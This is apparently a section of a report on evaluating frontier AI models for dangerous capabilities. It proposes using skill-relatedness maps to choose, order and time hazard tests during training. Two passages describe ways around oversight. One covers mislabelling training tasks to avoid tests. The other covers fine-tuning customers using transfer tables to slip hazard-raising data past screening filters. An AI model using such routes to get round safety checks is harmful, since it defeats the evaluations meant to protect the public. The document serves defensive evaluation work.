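The map can still change which test goes first. Suppose a high score puts the chance of a dangerous cyber gain at 10%, missing it would lead to $20 million of harm, and the detection rate is the same. The cyber test then prevents $1.6 million of harm on average, compared with $1.3 million for the biology test, so the cyber test goes first. Without the map's low score for biology, the biology test would have prevented $3.2 million on average and gone first.

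There are other reasons why a low score should not excuse a developer from testing. The map covers only the routes to a hazard that its maker thought of. It would have given almost no weight to the office tasks that improved programming in the Surge AI experiment. A direct test detects a gain whatever its cause, including hazardous text that a filter failed to remove. For a similar reason, Open Philanthropy prefers tests of specific dangerous capabilities, such as cyber attack, to tests of their general precursors, such as coding. A map score is a less direct measure of the hazard than either kind of test.

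Skipping tests that have low scores would also give developers a reason to mislabel training exercises. A company in a hurry could label a debugging exercise as technical writing, which has a relatedness of 0.2 to penetration testing in the earlier example, instead of software development, which has 0.8. The company would gain much less from false labels if a high score could add a test or bring one forward but a low score could never remove one.

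### Choosing when to test during training

Hazard tests are most useful when the developer can still act on them. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (August 7, 2026) announced that a few days of tests on Astra, an unreleased model, had found significant advances in both agentic coding and cybersecurity. OpenAI could not rule out that Astra had reached the company's Critical level for cyber attack. It paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security rules. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that, partly because of this result, OpenAI also stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks and put its largest planned run on hold.

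An evaluator with a map would have taken the jump in coding as a reason to test cyber skill immediately. But OpenAI seems to have measured both in the same few days, so the map would have saved little time. A map would be more useful to a developer that runs benign tests at every checkpoint and hazard tests only occasionally.

Such a developer could limit how much related improvement builds up between hazard tests. For example, the limit for cyber attack might be 5. If the model has gained 4 points at software development and 2 at network administration since the last cyber test, the relatedness scores from the earlier example give *R* = 0.8 × 4 + 0.6 × 2 = 4.4. One more point at software development would bring *R* to 5.2 and trigger the test. The developer would still need a fixed maximum interval between tests, because a model could become dangerous through work that the map rates as unrelated.

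The limit should be lower for a model near a dangerous threshold, because its success at whole exploits can rise steeply once it can do each step fairly reliably.

### Reviewing a new batch of training tasks

A developer could also use the map before training starts. Suppose a supplier offers 20,000 tasks, with 12,000 on fixing web pages, 5,000 on spreadsheets and 3,000 on repairing memory errors in C programs. The developer should look most closely at the memory-error tasks, because attackers often exploit such errors. A map of occupations would give these tasks the same score as the web page tasks, so the developer needs relatedness scores for individual tasks.

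To check a group that looks risky, the developer can train one small model on the whole batch and another on the same batch with those 3,000 tasks replaced by ordinary programming. If the first model does clearly better on cyber tests, the developer could drop the tasks, or keep them and arrange an early cyber test and tighter security. The Frontier Model Forum mentions that analysing threats before training can lead a company to change its training data. But dropping the tasks also makes the model less useful to people who defend software, because it then cannot repair memory errors.

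The reviewer works for the developer, so secrecy is not an obstacle here. The forecast could also become part of a record that outsiders later inspect. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. That documentation could include a list of task types and predicted hazard gains, and an auditor could later compare the predictions with the results.

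### Looking for hazards that no one tests

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored 12 companies' frameworks, and most came close to zero on commitments to identify unknown risks. A map could help identify such risks if the evaluator reverses the usual procedure of choosing a hazard and looking for related benign work. The evaluator would list the occupations closest to whatever a model has just improved at, then ask experts what a criminal could do with the skills of each occupation.

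For example, a model that gets better at bookkeeping and drafting contracts may also have improved at auditing and assessing insurance claims. An auditor knows which false entries other auditors overlook, and that knowledge could also help someone hide fraud in a company's accounts. If nobody has tested whether the model can do this, the experts can decide whether the possible harm is severe enough to justify a test. The map supplies only a list of candidates, and most will be unimportant or already covered.

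Failed forecasts can be just as useful. If every forecast is for a gain of 2 points on a biology test and the model gains 12, neither general capability nor the map explains the difference, and the evaluator can search the training record for the cause. Li and Neffke recommend using relatedness for much the same purpose in cities.

Job data are a weak guide to new kinds of work because surveys and employment records take years to reflect them. A map built from these sources would contain little about managing teams of AI agents, for example. The delay may matter less for established work, since the German job-switching pattern changed slowly. To map new work, an evaluator can use language models' ratings instead of job data, as Sartor and colleagues did for robots.

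Newer job data could make the map worse. If programmers come to spend most of their time checking code written by AI, future surveys will describe programming as review and supervision. A map built from those surveys might show a weaker link between programming and cyber attack, although the code that models train on would be as closely related to cyber attack as before. An evaluator may therefore do better to keep the older job descriptions and replace relatedness scores with measured transfer as results come in.

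### Who should see the map

A published map could help someone choose harmless-looking training that makes a model more dangerous. Customers of a fine-tuning service, who can train a company's closed model on their own data, would be best placed to exploit it. If the service screens out hazardous examples, they could use a table of measured transfer to choose permitted examples instead. A job map reveals less, since anyone could guess that programming is related to cyber attack.

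The map adds little to this danger for models that people can download. Casper and colleagues report that people have already fine-tuned thousands of open text models specifically to disable their safeguards. Someone with such a model can train it directly on hazardous material, so they don't need an indirect method.

An evaluator could publish the method, the benign part of the table and the overall accuracy, and share the measured effects on hazards only with developers and vetted auditors. If the evaluator also published a cryptographic hash of the frozen file (a short code that changes if anyone alters the contents), outsiders could later confirm that nobody had adjusted the forecasts. They would still have to trust the auditors about the hazard results.
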